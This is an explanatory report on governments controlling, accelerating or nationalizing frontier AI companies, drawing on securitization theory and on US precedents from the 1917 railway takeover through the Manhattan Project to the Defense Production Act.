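# When governments take control of AI development or order it to go faster: national security, precedents and conditions

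## What state direction of AI means

State direction of artificial intelligence (AI) is the use of government power to control how fast companies develop AI, who may use it and who owns the organisations that build it. It ranges from requiring companies to report test results to state ownership. Governments usually justify it on grounds of national security. They may argue, for instance, that a rival state might get ahead, or that the armed forces might depend on a supplier that can refuse them.

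State direction of AI mostly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the few companies that build it. In the United States these companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and no state owns any of them. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Controlling a model can therefore mean holding the weights, controlling the chips they run on, or having release authority, the power to decide whether, when and to whom the model becomes available. A government may want one of these kinds of control and care little about the others.

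### Speed, control and ownership

People often use the word "nationalization" for three different acts. An acceleration mandate is a binding government order, or a funded programme with deadlines, to develop or deploy AI faster. A takeover gives the state the final decision over a company's models, facilities or staff. Nationalization in the strict sense makes the state the owner of the company or its assets. A government can do any of these without the other two.

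China's "AI Plus" policy aims to speed up the use of AI across industry, services, science and public administration without a state takeover of AI companies. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 essay in the Cairo Review, says that Beijing pursues such goals by building computing platforms, directing procurement and setting standards, while private companies keep their formal autonomy. Chinese authorities can pressure those companies in other ways, but the state does not need to run AI firms to spread AI through the economy.

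The United States government exercised control without ownership the same month, when it directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, a model that Anthropic had judged ready for the public. Officials believed that someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic disputed that the problem justified so broad a measure. The company kept its shares, staff and model weights, but temporarily lost control over who could use that one product.

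A government can also own part of a company without directing it. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about a tenth in the chipmaker Intel as a passive investor without a board seat, and Intel's managers continued to run the company. The Cairo Review treats the stake as a possible precedent for the public shareholdings in AI companies that President Trump suggested in June 2026.

The Fable 5 restriction also suggests that a state that takes control of AI doesn't necessarily want more of it sooner. An official who can withhold a model from the public can use the same power to require that the army receive it early.

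### The range of control

The Cairo Review arranges the possible measures as a staged escalation, from visibility through conditional permission and operational integration to ownership.

Visibility means that the government learns what companies are doing, through mandatory reports, tests of models, disclosure of large computing clusters and notice of incidents. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of powerful models to share safety-test results. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Governments have observed other industries more closely for decades. The US nuclear regulator, for example, stations its own inspectors at power plants. Visibility leaves every decision with the company, but the other steps depend on it, since officials cannot refuse permission for a training run they do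 not know about.

Under conditional permission, a company needs the government's consent before it does certain things. The state might approve some deployments and block others, limit a model to users with verified identities, or forbid the publication of weights. Drug makers similarly need approval before they sell a medicine. Timing matters more with weights than with most products, because a regulator can pull a drug from pharmacies but can't retrieve every copy of a model's weights once a developer has published them.

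Operational integration brings the state into the company's daily work. Some development moves into classified programmes and secure facilities. Officials direct part of the computing capacity and arrange priority access to chips and electricity, and the government becomes a customer that the company cannot afford to lose. The government also comes to depend on the company. A military that plans its operations around a model will want assurance that the supplier cannot withdraw it. The conflict between the Pentagon and Anthropic in 2026 began over which military uses the company could rule out.

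Ownership comes last in this sequence, and it varies in degree. A state can acquire a minority stake, a majority stake (as the US government did in General Motors in 2009) or the whole company. It can also hold a "golden share", a single share that lets it veto major decisions.

Soft nationalization is an increase in state control through rules, contracts, access rights and equity stakes while the company stays private. The term entered AI policy debate in 2024 in response to predictions that Washington would merge the leading companies into one government project, modelled on the wartime atomic bomb programme. Its proponents argued that the government could meet nearly all its security aims by combining smaller measures. Full nationalization, they argued, would force it to buy or seize parts of some of the world's largest corporations and would remove the competition that had put American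 companies ahead. The Cairo Review makes a similar forecast and also cites legal obstacles to full nationalization, including compensation, intellectual property and constitutional limits. It predicts that the leading companies will come to resemble defense contractors, with private owners, security clearances and a duty to put the government first in a crisis.

The range mixes ownership, meaning who holds the shares and collects the profits, with control, meaning who decides. More of one need not bring more of the other. A golden share gives a government a great deal of control with almost no ownership, while the Intel stake gave it a great deal of ownership with almost no control. Ownership should therefore not automatically count as the most severe step. A private company that needs a permit for every training run has less freedom than a state-owned one with an independent board. Ownership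 mainly makes control more durable, because a majority owner can replace the management and does not have to renegotiate when a contract runs out.

A second complaint is that the term "soft nationalization" covers too much. If reporting rules and government contracts count, then so does the ordinary regulation of banks, airlines and medicines. People who would accept some oversight of AI may also reject it under that name. The term is most useful where the state has gained a real say over what a company builds, releases or refuses to do, which reporting rules alone do not give it.

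The forecast is also open to doubt. The practical obstacles to full nationalization matter a great deal as long as officials see AI as only an important industry. If they came to believe that one more training run would decide the balance of world power, compensation claims and shareholder lawsuits would seem minor, and the result might be full state ownership or something close to it. How far a government goes therefore depends a good deal on what its leaders believe about the technology and who persuaded them.

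### How a technology becomes a security matter

The standard account of that persuasion is securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Their approach is known as the Copenhagen School. In this theory, a speaker claims that something threatens the survival of something people value, such as the nation, and an audience accepts both the claim and measures that it would not tolerate in normal politics. The claim alone is a "securitizing move", which becomes a securitization only if the audience accepts it.

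Securitization theory borrows from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who observed that saying certain sentences performs an act, such as making a promise. A promise is neither true nor false, but it can succeed or fail depending on the circumstances. Stritzel's *Towards a Theory of Securitization* (2007) explains that scholars of securitization likewise set aside whether a threat is real and study what happens once somebody declares it. Stritzel quotes Wæver, who wrote that a state representative uttering the word "security" claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it".

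Three conditions make success more likely. The speaker follows the usual form of security arguments, presenting the matter as an urgent question of survival that comes before everything else. The speaker has authority with the audience. The alleged threat has features that make the claim more believable; a rival army on a border, for example, is easier to present as a danger than a fall in school results.

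Frontier AI offers many examples of this move. In January 2025, the day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement addressed to the new president. It read, "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War," according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Wang presented defeat by China as the threat and proposed a five-point plan in response. He was a businessman appealing to a president who could order the measures himself, whereas in the textbook case a leader asks the public to consent to what the leader wants to do.

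People who call for government action on AI can also prompt measures they did not ask for. Leaders of AI companies have compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons to argue for caution, and in some cases for staying ahead of China. The Cairo Review argues that such comparisons give governments a reason to take over decisions about release and access, and eventually the companies themselves. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has rejected the comparison, saying that his chips are also used for video games and medical imaging. Nvidia profits from selling those chips widely, so he also has an interest in the argument.

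Claims of this kind succeed more easily in some settings than in others. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) applies the theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that would match people across most intellectual work. It argues that the existing rivalry between the United States and China makes audiences receptive, as with export controls on semiconductors, and that security agencies have a further advantage because they can classify the evidence. Everyday experience makes audiences less receptive, because people who use AI at work may find talk of an existential threat hard to connect with what they see.

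The audience is the weakest part of the theory. Stritzel points out that it is often unclear which audience counts or when exactly it has been persuaded, and asks what the model can mean when the speaker is a dictator. This is a practical problem for any comparison between Washington and Beijing. Floyd, in *Extraordinary or ordinary measures*, drops the audience. Under her test, a securitization succeeds if someone identifies a threat that justifies a response, the speaker or someone acting on the speaker's instructions then changes their behavior, and the speaker justifies the action by that same threat. Historians can check each part against speeches, orders and budgets. But her test leaves out consent, which matters again when a legislature, a court or a company refuses to go along.

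The international-relations blog Duck of Minerva also faults the theory for describing a process without fully explaining what causes it, and for giving too little room to the people who argue back. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares the United States, the European Union and China, finds that the theory explains how AI reached the security agenda but offers little on how governments turn the threat into administrative practice. Each government does this through its existing institutions. In China, these lead officials to treat threats as problems of social stability and national development that the state responds to as a whole.

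### When a technology is strategic

Securitization theory leaves open whether a technology deserves the attention. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, try to answer that question with a formula:

Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on others. Because of it, companies and individual branches of the armed forces acting in their own interest will handle the asset badly from the nation's point of view. "Nationalization" here means the degree to which the externality favours one nation over its rivals. "Rivalry" is a less confusing name, since the term has nothing to do with state ownership.

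Because the factors multiply, an asset that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. Machine guns are essential to infantry, but most countries can easily make or buy them, so they create no externality that needs high-level attention. A better brewing method might give its inventor a lasting lead over competitors without affecting national power. ITER, the international fusion project, is important and too costly for any company, but its results will spread across countries and rivalry is low.

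Ding and Dafoe distinguish three kinds of externality. Cumulative externalities arise when early leaders build barriers that latecomers struggle to overcome, as with aircraft engines. Infrastructure externalities arise when a technology improves much of the economy or the military but its makers capture only part of the gain, as with railways. Dependency externalities arise when a country relies on a few suppliers that an enemy could cut off.

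Oil scores highly on importance, externalities and rivalry. It is important because modern armies and economies run on it. Its externalities arise because a few large producers dominate the market, its use raises the performance of whole economies and fleets, and importers can lose their supply. Japan's experience shows the rivalry. It depended on the United States for about 80 percent of its oil, and the American embargo of 1941 severely damaged its forces. The different externalities can also conflict. When Churchill considered moving the British navy from coal to oil, he had to weigh faster ships against dependence on distant wells.

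For AI, Ding and Dafoe consider the infrastructure externality central. They class AI with electricity as a general-purpose technology, whose benefits spread so widely and slowly that private investors cannot capture most of them. They wrote before today's frontier models existed, and the scale of private investment since then weakens the case that companies will spend too little on building models. It is weaker evidence about whether they will spend enough on protecting the weights. The cumulative externality looks stronger now, because the cost of training keeps most newcomers out. Dependency lies mainly in chips and the machines that make them. American companies held about half the world market for those machines. Export controls could turn that position into leverage over China, but could also shift sales to Japanese and European competitors.

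Rivalry is the hardest factor to score for frontier AI because policy changes it. Much of the advantage stays in one country if a company keeps its model's weights secret, but foreign developers can use the model too if the company publishes them. Even a grave danger can score low on rivalry. An engineered disease that spread to every country would harm rivals alike, so under this formula it gives a government reason to regulate and cooperate with other states, but little reason to race them.

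A high score does not justify a takeover. Ding and Dafoe warn against moving straight from the label "strategic" to industrial policy, since governments waste money and back the wrong projects. They also show that officials can misapply the label. In 1986 the US government treated the whole machine-tool industry as strategic, including standard tools that several countries could supply, and negotiated limits on imports from Japan and other countries. The limits also held back new European suppliers who were reducing American dependence on Japan. Meanwhile, officials overlooked a rayon fiber needed for missiles and rockets until 1988, when the military learned that its only producer, Avtex, was about to close.

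### Four questions for each episode

Governments have directed private industry in the name of security many times, with very different instruments and results. Four questions make the episodes comparable.

1. Who named the threat? The speaker may be a president, a general or a company that stands to gain from the remedy, and it matters whether anyone with the power to refuse had to agree.
2. Which instrument did the government use? A deadline, a permit, a contract and a purchase of shares do different things, and only some of them make development faster.
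3. What did the owners keep? They may retain their shares and profits while losing the choice of customers, or lose the property and receive compensation. For an AI company the list includes the weights and the right to refuse particular uses.
4. How did control end? A law may set an expiry date, a court may strike the measure down, or the state may hand the property back. In some cases control outlasts the emergency that justified it.

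## 1917 to 1945: railways, radio, rubber and the atomic bomb

The United States entered the First World War in April 1917, and within sixteen months its government had taken control of the country's radio stations, railways, telegraphs and telephones. The railways had broken down under wartime traffic before the government took them over, but the telephones were working. In the Second World War the government also paid for new industries, including those that made synthetic rubber and the atomic bomb.

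### The railways, 1917 to 1920

In early November 1917, more than 180,000 loaded freight cars stood at East Coast ports, according to the magazine Financial History (2024). Ships bound for Europe waited there for coal, which the same congestion was holding up inland. The railways were short of 148,000 empty cars. The shortage had already passed 114,000 cars by the end of 1916, Financial History reports.

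The companies first tried to solve the problem themselves. A board of railway executives kept shipments out of the most crowded areas and sent out only full cars, which helped cut the shortage to 33,000 cars by July 1917. When the shortage returned in the autumn, the board ordered every railway east of Chicago to share its locomotives, cars, terminals and track. About a week later the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, told Congress that voluntary cooperation could never do enough. It said that either Congress could suspend most of the antitrust laws and help the railways run as one organisation, or the government could take them over.

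President Woodrow Wilson announced a takeover of the railways on 26 December. In his statement, *Government Assumption of Control of Transportation Systems* (1917), he praised the railway executives and explained why they had failed. Running the railways as one system meant moving traffic from one company's line to another's. The first company lost income, and the board had no power to compensate it. Several companies had obeyed the board and lost money. This is an externality of the kind Ding and Dafoe describe.

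Congress had already authorised Wilson to take control of transport in wartime, in an army spending act of August 1916. Janson and Yoo (2013), in *The Wires Go to War*, a history of the telephone takeover, write that railway companies welcomed federal control as a refuge from competition. Wilson's proclamation put the treasury secretary, William McAdoo, in charge and gave McAdoo's orders precedence over those of state and federal regulators. The companies' directors, officers and employees kept their posts, and the companies could continue paying regular dividends.

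The railway owners kept their shares and received what amounted to rent. The Federal Control Act of March 1918 (U.S. Congress, 1918) let the president guarantee each railway up to its average annual operating income for the three years to June 1917. The government kept anything the railways earned beyond that. A company that reached no agreement with the government could receive up to 90 percent of the estimated sum and pursue the rest before a board of referees, then in the Court of Claims. The act also created a $500 million revolving fund and required the government to return each railway in substantially as good repair as when it took control.

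McAdoo's managers could do things that the voluntary board could not. They ignored the routes that shippers asked for when another was faster, and in places they ran the single tracks of two companies as one double track. They held freight until someone had confirmed that it could be unloaded promptly at its destination. By November 1918, Financial History reports, the shortage of 148,000 cars had become a small surplus. The fighting stopped that month, which makes the comparison look slightly better than it should, but most of the improvement must have come during the war.

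Control of the railways was expensive. According to Janson and Yoo, McAdoo's administration raised wages repeatedly and extended the eight-hour day to all railway workers, and the railways ran a substantial deficit despite a 28 percent increase in rates. Sources give similar figures for the total cost but differ on what the money covered. Financial History puts the payment to the companies at just over $1 billion, while the encyclopedia entry *Railroad Administration, US* puts the government's total spending at $1.12 billion, mostly on improvements and equipment.

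Congress had limited federal control to 21 months after the formal peace and stated in the same act that it was not deciding future policy on railway ownership. McAdoo asked for five more years. The companies were in no hurry to get their lines back, since he had allowed higher rates than the old regulator, and the unions liked the wages he paid. The shippers, whose payments covered the higher rates and wages, wanted the old system back. Wilson forced Congress to act by announcing that he would end control on 1 March 1920, and it passed the *Transportation Act of 1920* two days before that date. The companies got their railways back with a two-year guarantee of a 5.5 percent return. Officials were still settling the accounts years later, and the National Archives' *Records of the United States Railroad Administration* dates the agency's abolition to 1939.

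### Telephones and telegraphs, 1918 to 1919

No comparable breakdown preceded the takeover of the wires. The nearest thing to an emergency was a threatened strike by telegraph operators. Their union had called it for April 1918 and again for July, but backed down both times.

Albert Burleson, the postmaster general, had repeatedly recommended public ownership of the telegraph and telephone wires in his annual reports since 1913. In June 1918 he told Congress that only government control could keep spies out of the network and prevent a paralysis that might harm the army's preparations. A House committee then heard three witnesses, Burleson and the secretaries of war and the navy, all known supporters of permanent public ownership. The president of Western Union, a telegraph company, told a Senate committee that he saw no need for a takeover.

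The House needed little persuading. Representative Martin Madden said during the debate that if Wilson asked for a power to help him win the war, there was "no man in the House who will not vote to give it to him". Supporters of the bill promptly produced a letter from Wilson, and the House passed it by 222 votes to 4. In securitization theory's terms, the House was an audience that had promised its consent before hearing the speaker. Congress did, however, require control to end with the ratification of peace, and it had let an earlier bill for permanent control die in committee.

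Wilson had assured Congress that he would use the power only if the telegraph operators went on strike. He signed the resolution on 16 July 1918. Six days later, though there had been no strike, he issued a proclamation taking over the wires from the end of the month. Under the proclamation, the president would decide what compensation was just, and an owner who disagreed would receive 75 percent of that amount and could sue for the rest (President of the United States, 1918).

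AT&T, which dominated the telephone industry, had no reason to sue. Its president, Theodore Vail, told Burleson, "You fix it, and I'll be satisfied." In October Burleson approved a contract that preserved the company's dividend of $8 a share and the fees it collected from its local operating companies. The government also agreed to pay AT&T's taxes and cover any losses. Janson and Yoo conclude that the government in effect guaranteed AT&T its previous rate of return and took on all the risk. Burleson had nobody who could run a telephone network, so the companies' managers kept running them, and from January 1919 industry executives held every seat on the operating board.

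Owners who disagreed with Burleson fared worse. In December 1918, a month after the armistice, the Commercial Cable Company refused to combine its Atlantic cables with Western Union's. Burleson gave management of the company's cables to the president of Western Union, its chief rival. When the company still resisted, he removed its officers, directors and owners from any supervisory role and put a member of the operating board in charge.

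Burleson wanted a single national telephone system and used his wartime powers to order one. He told competing companies to plan mergers and approved 34 of them. He also introduced installation charges, raised long-distance rates by 20 percent and approved higher local rates. Together the increases came to about $50 million. Regulators in ten states won injunctions against some of them, but in June 1919 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that the federal war power extended even to local telephone rates. The system still lost money, and the Treasury paid just over $13 million to cover the deficit.

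By then almost nobody wanted federal control to continue. Telephone workers had struck across much of New England in April, and their unions had found the government a harder opponent than the companies. State regulators wanted their power over rates back. Vail wrote to Congress in May asking it to return his company's property, and the government returned the wires at midnight on 31 July 1919, a year after taking them.

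The telephone mergers outlasted the takeover. Janson and Yoo argue that historians have overstated the role of telephone economics in AT&T's return to monopoly and understated Burleson's. They also see the return of the wires as an example of the general difficulty governments have in running industries that constantly need capital and whose technology changes fast. AT&T had to invest about $150 for each new telephone, and it installed 168,000 in the first three months of 1919.

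### Radio and the founding of RCA

Wilson took control of radio on the day the United States entered the war, under a 1912 law that let the president close or use any station in wartime, with compensation to its owner. The Navy had argued for government control of radio before the war, and Wilson was not responding to a shortage. The Navy added more than fifty commercial stations to its own network, closed the others and made amateurs take down their antennas.

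Naval control did solve a patent problem that the companies had been unable to resolve. Several owners held patents on vacuum tubes and other essential equipment, so each could stop the others from building a good transmitter or receiver. The Navy promised its manufacturers protection from patent suits. When the Supreme Court rejected the government's reading of the existing law, Congress passed a new one in 1918 that let patent owners claim compensation only from the government, so they could no longer block production.

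Ten days after the armistice, the Navy's allies in Congress introduced a bill to make its control of radio permanent. The companies and amateur operators opposed it, and so did much of the House, where members were angry that the Navy had been buying radio companies. One congressman said the House should impeach the secretary of the navy. The committee shelved the bill, and Congress prohibited further purchases.

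The Navy still did not want to return long-distance radio to American Marconi, the leading operator, which it believed British interests controlled. British Marconi was trying to buy the best transmitters in the world from General Electric. According to Howeth's *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963), it offered just over $3 million for 24 of them and, when General Electric asked for royalties instead, another $1 million towards development costs. On 7 April 1919, according to a participant's account in *Radio Broadcast*, Admiral William Bullard presented the Navy's case against foreign control to General Electric's officials in New York.

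According to the historical site United States Early Radio History, the government pressed American Marconi hard to sell, and officials persuaded General Electric to buy. The resulting company, the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), was incorporated on 17 October 1919 with General Electric as its main shareholder, according to the Naval Submarine League. RCA acquired American Marconi's assets in exchange for stock. Under RCA's charter, only American citizens could be officers or directors, and foreigners could own no more than a fifth of the shares. RCA, General Electric and AT&T then licensed their patents to one another. This is the closest of the wartime cases to soft nationalization, because the Navy arranged a private monopoly under American control after failing to get a state monopoly from Congress.

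### Synthetic rubber, 1940 to 1955

Japan's conquest of Malaya and the Dutch East Indies in early 1942 cut the United States off from about nine-tenths of its natural rubber. The army could not move without tyres, and new rubber trees take years to yield. American companies knew how to make synthetic rubber, but it cost more than natural rubber, so a company that built a large plant for the war could expect cheap imports to ruin it once the war ended.

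The government had begun to prepare in June 1940, when it set up the Rubber Reserve Company to build a stockpile. After Pearl Harbor it launched a full acceleration mandate. It paid about $700 million for 51 plants and kept ownership of them, while rubber, oil and chemical companies ran them under contract. On 19 December 1941, Standard Oil of New Jersey and the four largest tyre makers signed an agreement, under government sponsorship, to pool patents and technical information. They settled on a common recipe for a general-purpose rubber made from the chemicals butadiene and styrene, so a discovery in one plant could help the others.

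The programme started badly. Oil companies wanted to make the butadiene from petroleum, while farm-state politicians wanted to make it from grain alcohol. In August 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt vetoed a bill that would have created a separate agency for rubber made from farm products, and asked a committee under the financier Bernard Baruch to settle the dispute. In September the committee recommended building both kinds of plant and appointing a single rubber administrator. It also recommended nationwide petrol rationing and a speed limit of 35 miles an hour, mainly to save tyres. Roosevelt appointed William Jeffers, a railway president, as rubber administrator.

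Synthetic rubber output rose from about 8,000 tons in 1941 to 22,000 in 1942 and 230,000 in 1943. It passed 700,000 tons in 1944 and 800,000 in 1945, more rubber than the country had used in a typical year before the war. Alcohol plants, which were quicker to bring into production, supplied most of the butadiene in 1943, so the decision to back both methods saved time.

The government kept the synthetic rubber plants for a decade after the war. Natural rubber was available again, but the Korean War made officials reluctant to rely on it. In 1953 Congress authorized the sale of the plants, and private companies bought most of them in 1955. Many of the buyers had been running them since the war.

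### The Manhattan Project

Refugee scientists were the first to warn the American government about an atomic bomb. On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to Roosevelt that the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had largely drafted. They wrote that a chain reaction in uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. Roosevelt read the letter in October and set up a committee with a first budget of $6,000. He accepted that the danger deserved study but was not convinced that it called for extraordinary measures.

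In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, England, calculated that a bomb would need a small quantity of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that sustains a fast chain reaction. Earlier estimates had been in tons of ordinary uranium. The British government's MAUD Committee reported in July 1941 that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would be enough and that the first bomb might be ready by the end of 1943. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, took these findings to Roosevelt on 9 October, two months before Pearl Harbor. Roosevelt told him to find out as fast as possible whether the United States could build a bomb and at what cost.

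In June 1942 Roosevelt approved a plan to have the Army build the production plants. The Army created the Manhattan Engineer District that August, and in September it put Leslie Groves, an engineer officer who had overseen construction of the Pentagon, in charge. Groves had priority for scarce materials and labour. Nobody knew which way of making bomb material would work, so he pursued several at once. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235 by different methods, and reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium. A laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the weapons.

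Private companies and universities did most of the work under contract. Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide ran the main uranium plants, the University of California administered Los Alamos, and the chemical company DuPont built and ran Hanford. Critics had accused DuPont of profiting from the First World War. To avoid the same charge, it accepted only its costs and a fee of one dollar, and gave up any claim to patents from the work. The government owned the plants and their product and bore the financial risk, but it did not take over any of these companies. The people who lost property were mostly farmers and other residents whom the Army forced to sell their land at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and many of them thought they were paid too little.

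The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945, and in its most expensive year it took about 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product. Its workforce peaked at roughly 125,000 people in mid-1944. Los Alamos, the best-known site, accounted for only about 4 percent of the cost. Most of the money went into enriching uranium and producing plutonium.

Groves told people only what their work required, and most workers at Oak Ridge learned what they had been making when they heard the news of Hiroshima. The Army budgeted the money under vague headings, and officials told a handful of congressional leaders about the project only in February 1944. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating wartime spending, asked about one of the sites in 1943 but dropped the inquiry when the secretary of war asked him to. He received his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, almost two weeks after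 he became president. The Soviet Union had for some time known far more about the project than Truman had, because the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies were passing it information from inside.

### The German race

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939. Chemists in Berlin had discovered that uranium atoms could split, Germany had excellent physicists, and its army had begun a uranium programme. But in 1942 German officials concluded that the work would not produce a weapon in time to affect the war, and they continued to fund only small-scale research on a reactor. The Americans didn't know this and kept working as though they might be behind.

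In 1943 the Army formed a scientific intelligence mission, Alsos, to follow the Allied armies and find out what the Germans had achieved. Its scientific head, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, reached Strasbourg after its capture in November 1944 and read the papers that the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had left there. Goudsmit concluded that Germany was nowhere near having an atomic bomb. Its scientists had not yet achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago had achieved in December 1942.

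The American work continued at full speed. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British group at Los Alamos, left at the end of 1944. He is the only scientist known to have quit the project on moral grounds. He had joined because he thought that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using one. When he heard that the Germans had given up trying to build one, he asked to go home.

In a 1985 essay, Rotblat described why his colleagues had stayed. The most common reason was scientific curiosity. They wanted to see whether their calculations were right and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others believed the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan. Some shared his doubts but feared for their careers. Most, he wrote, had no strong moral objection and were content to let others decide. Rotblat was describing other people's motives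 forty years later, so his sense of how common each one was may be inaccurate.

The purpose had also shifted at the top. Rotblat recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real aim was to subdue the Soviet Union. Nobody else confirmed the remark, but Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy within about two weeks of taking charge. By the time the intelligence arrived in late 1944, the government had spent most of the money and the plants were about to deliver, so stopping would have meant writing off the investment. The United States was also still at war with Japan. The Army tested a plutonium bomb on 16 July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered, and American aircraft bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

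Roosevelt's decision to start the bomb project looks sound given what he knew in 1941, because a German monopoly on the bomb would have been catastrophic enough to justify acting on even a small chance of it. But the German threat is a much weaker justification for the decision to continue. Nobody had agreed beforehand what evidence would be a reason to stop, and secrecy kept the new information from most of the people who might have questioned going on.

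### Common features and differences

Wilson and Roosevelt used these powers when the country was fighting a war or expected to join one. This made extraordinary measures easier to accept, and in the First World War it also gave Congress a natural point at which to end them. Contractors also had a guaranteed market, because the government bought the rubber plants' output and was the only buyer for an atomic bomb.

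The two Second World War programmes also had a defined product. Officials could count tons of rubber and test a bomb. McAdoo could similarly count missing freight cars. Burleson had no such target, and much of what he did with the telephone system, such as arranging mergers, had little to do with winning the war.

Only the rubber programme and the Manhattan Project accelerated the development of a technology on a large scale, and both did so mainly by building new plants. Government control of the railways got more out of existing equipment. The telephone takeover held back growth for a while, because Burleson set the first installation charges partly to discourage new subscribers while labour and materials were scarce. Those who later proposed a Manhattan Project for AI had a precedent for state-funded construction under contract, not for seizing companies that are already growing quickly.

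Owners generally did well. The railways and AT&T received guaranteed incomes, and the operators of the rubber plants were well placed to buy them. The companies that lost out were mainly those that wanted to refuse, such as Commercial Cable.

Government control ended most cleanly where private owners were waiting to take their property back and Congress had set a limit in advance. Ending control of rubber, where the government owned the plants, took ten years and a special law. The atomic plants had no previous owners, and nobody in Congress seriously proposed selling them when the war ended. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved them from the Army to a civilian commission and kept them under government ownership.

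## 1946 to 1954: the laws of peacetime command and their limits

Much of what an American president can order private industry to do in peacetime still rests on laws and court rulings from 1946 to 1954. The earliest of these laws, the Atomic Energy Act, went further than most wartime controls by giving the federal government ownership of fissionable material and control over nearly all knowledge of how to make and use it.

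### The atomic monopoly

The Army had run the bomb project, and the War Department wanted officers to have a large role in the agency that would replace it. The bill it backed in October 1945 would have allowed serving officers to head the agency. Scientists who had worked on the bomb lobbied against military control, and Truman came to support a rival bill by Senator Brien McMahon. Truman signed it as the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946.

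The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission, a body of five civilians whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The commission took over the Army's plants and laboratories in January 1947, and military officers advised it through a liaison committee. Congress, which had known almost nothing about the Manhattan Project, set up a joint committee that the commission had to keep fully informed.

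The commission owned all fissile material in the country, such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and nearly all the facilities that could produce it. Private companies could mine uranium, but they needed a licence to transfer the ore. Nobody could patent an atomic weapon or a process useful only for making fissile material. Contractors such as General Electric and Union Carbide ran the plants for the government, much as contractors had during the war.

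Under the act, all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using it for power counted as "restricted data" unless the commission decided that publication was safe. In ordinary classification, an official decides that releasing a particular document would do harm, and marks it. Restricted data needed no such decision, so a physicist who worked out a bomb design at home, with no government money or access to secret papers, could break the law by publishing it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Someone who disclosed restricted data in order to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

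Courts have hardly tested whether this rule is compatible with free speech. In 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge in Wisconsin to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The author had relied on unclassified sources and interviews. The government dropped the case six months later, after others had published similar information, and no appeals court ruled on the question.

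### Why Congress let companies in

The lead that the monopoly protected soon shrank. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. Britain, which had shared its research during the war and then lost access to American research under the 1946 act, tested one in October 1952. By then several countries were also planning reactors to generate electricity. American manufacturers and electricity companies couldn't own a reactor or its fuel, and most couldn't see the research, so they had little reason to spend their own money on reactors.

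In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that countries share nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and two months later he asked Congress to change the law. Opponents in the Senate argued that taxpayers had paid for the technology and that a few large companies would collect the profits. Eisenhower signed the revised Atomic Energy Act on 30 August 1954.

Companies could now build, own and operate reactors under a licence from the commission. The government still owned the fuel and leased it to them until 1964, when Congress permitted private ownership. Companies could patent civilian inventions, although for the first five years the commission could make them license important ones to competitors. Restricted data remained secret, but the commission could give companies access to it and had to keep reviewing what it could release.

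In the 1954 act, Congress also kept a way to take back control. If Congress declares a war or national emergency, the nuclear regulator may suspend licences, recover nuclear material, and enter and operate private reactors. The government must pay for any damage. A licensing law for frontier AI could include the same condition, and a company that accepted the licence would know about it in advance.

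Permission alone did not bring in much private money. Companies feared that one reactor accident could bankrupt them. In 1957 Congress capped their liability and committed the government to covering most of the possible claims.

### Invention secrecy

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which Truman signed in February 1952, extends beyond atomic energy to any invention for which someone seeks an American patent. The Patent Office shows defense agencies the applications that might affect national security. If an agency concludes that publication would be harmful, the Patent Office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. In peacetime an order lasts for up to a year, but the government can renew it as often as it thinks necessary. Inventors who violate an order can lose their claim to a patent and go to prison for up to two years.

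Inventors can seek compensation for the damage an order does and for any use the government makes of the invention. Throughout the 2010s, more than 5,000 orders were in force. However, such orders would give the government little control over an AI company, because the act depends on somebody filing for a patent, and a company can keep its training methods and model weights as trade secrets instead.

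### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the government demand more of a technology rather than hold it back, as the secrecy laws do. Truman asked for the DPA's powers after North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, and the act became law on 8 September. In *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, a report for Congress, Neenan and Nicastro (2023) trace the act to two war powers acts of 1941 and 1942 that had mostly lapsed. The original DPA had seven parts, or titles, and Congress let four expire in 1953.

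| Title | What it covered in 1950 | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| I | Priority for defense orders; allocation of materials and facilities | Congress has kept renewing it |
| II | Requisition of property | Lapsed in June 1953 |
| III | Loans and purchases to expand production | Congress has kept renewing it |
| IV | Wage and price controls | Lapsed in April 1953 |
| V | Settlement of labour disputes | Lapsed in April 1953 |
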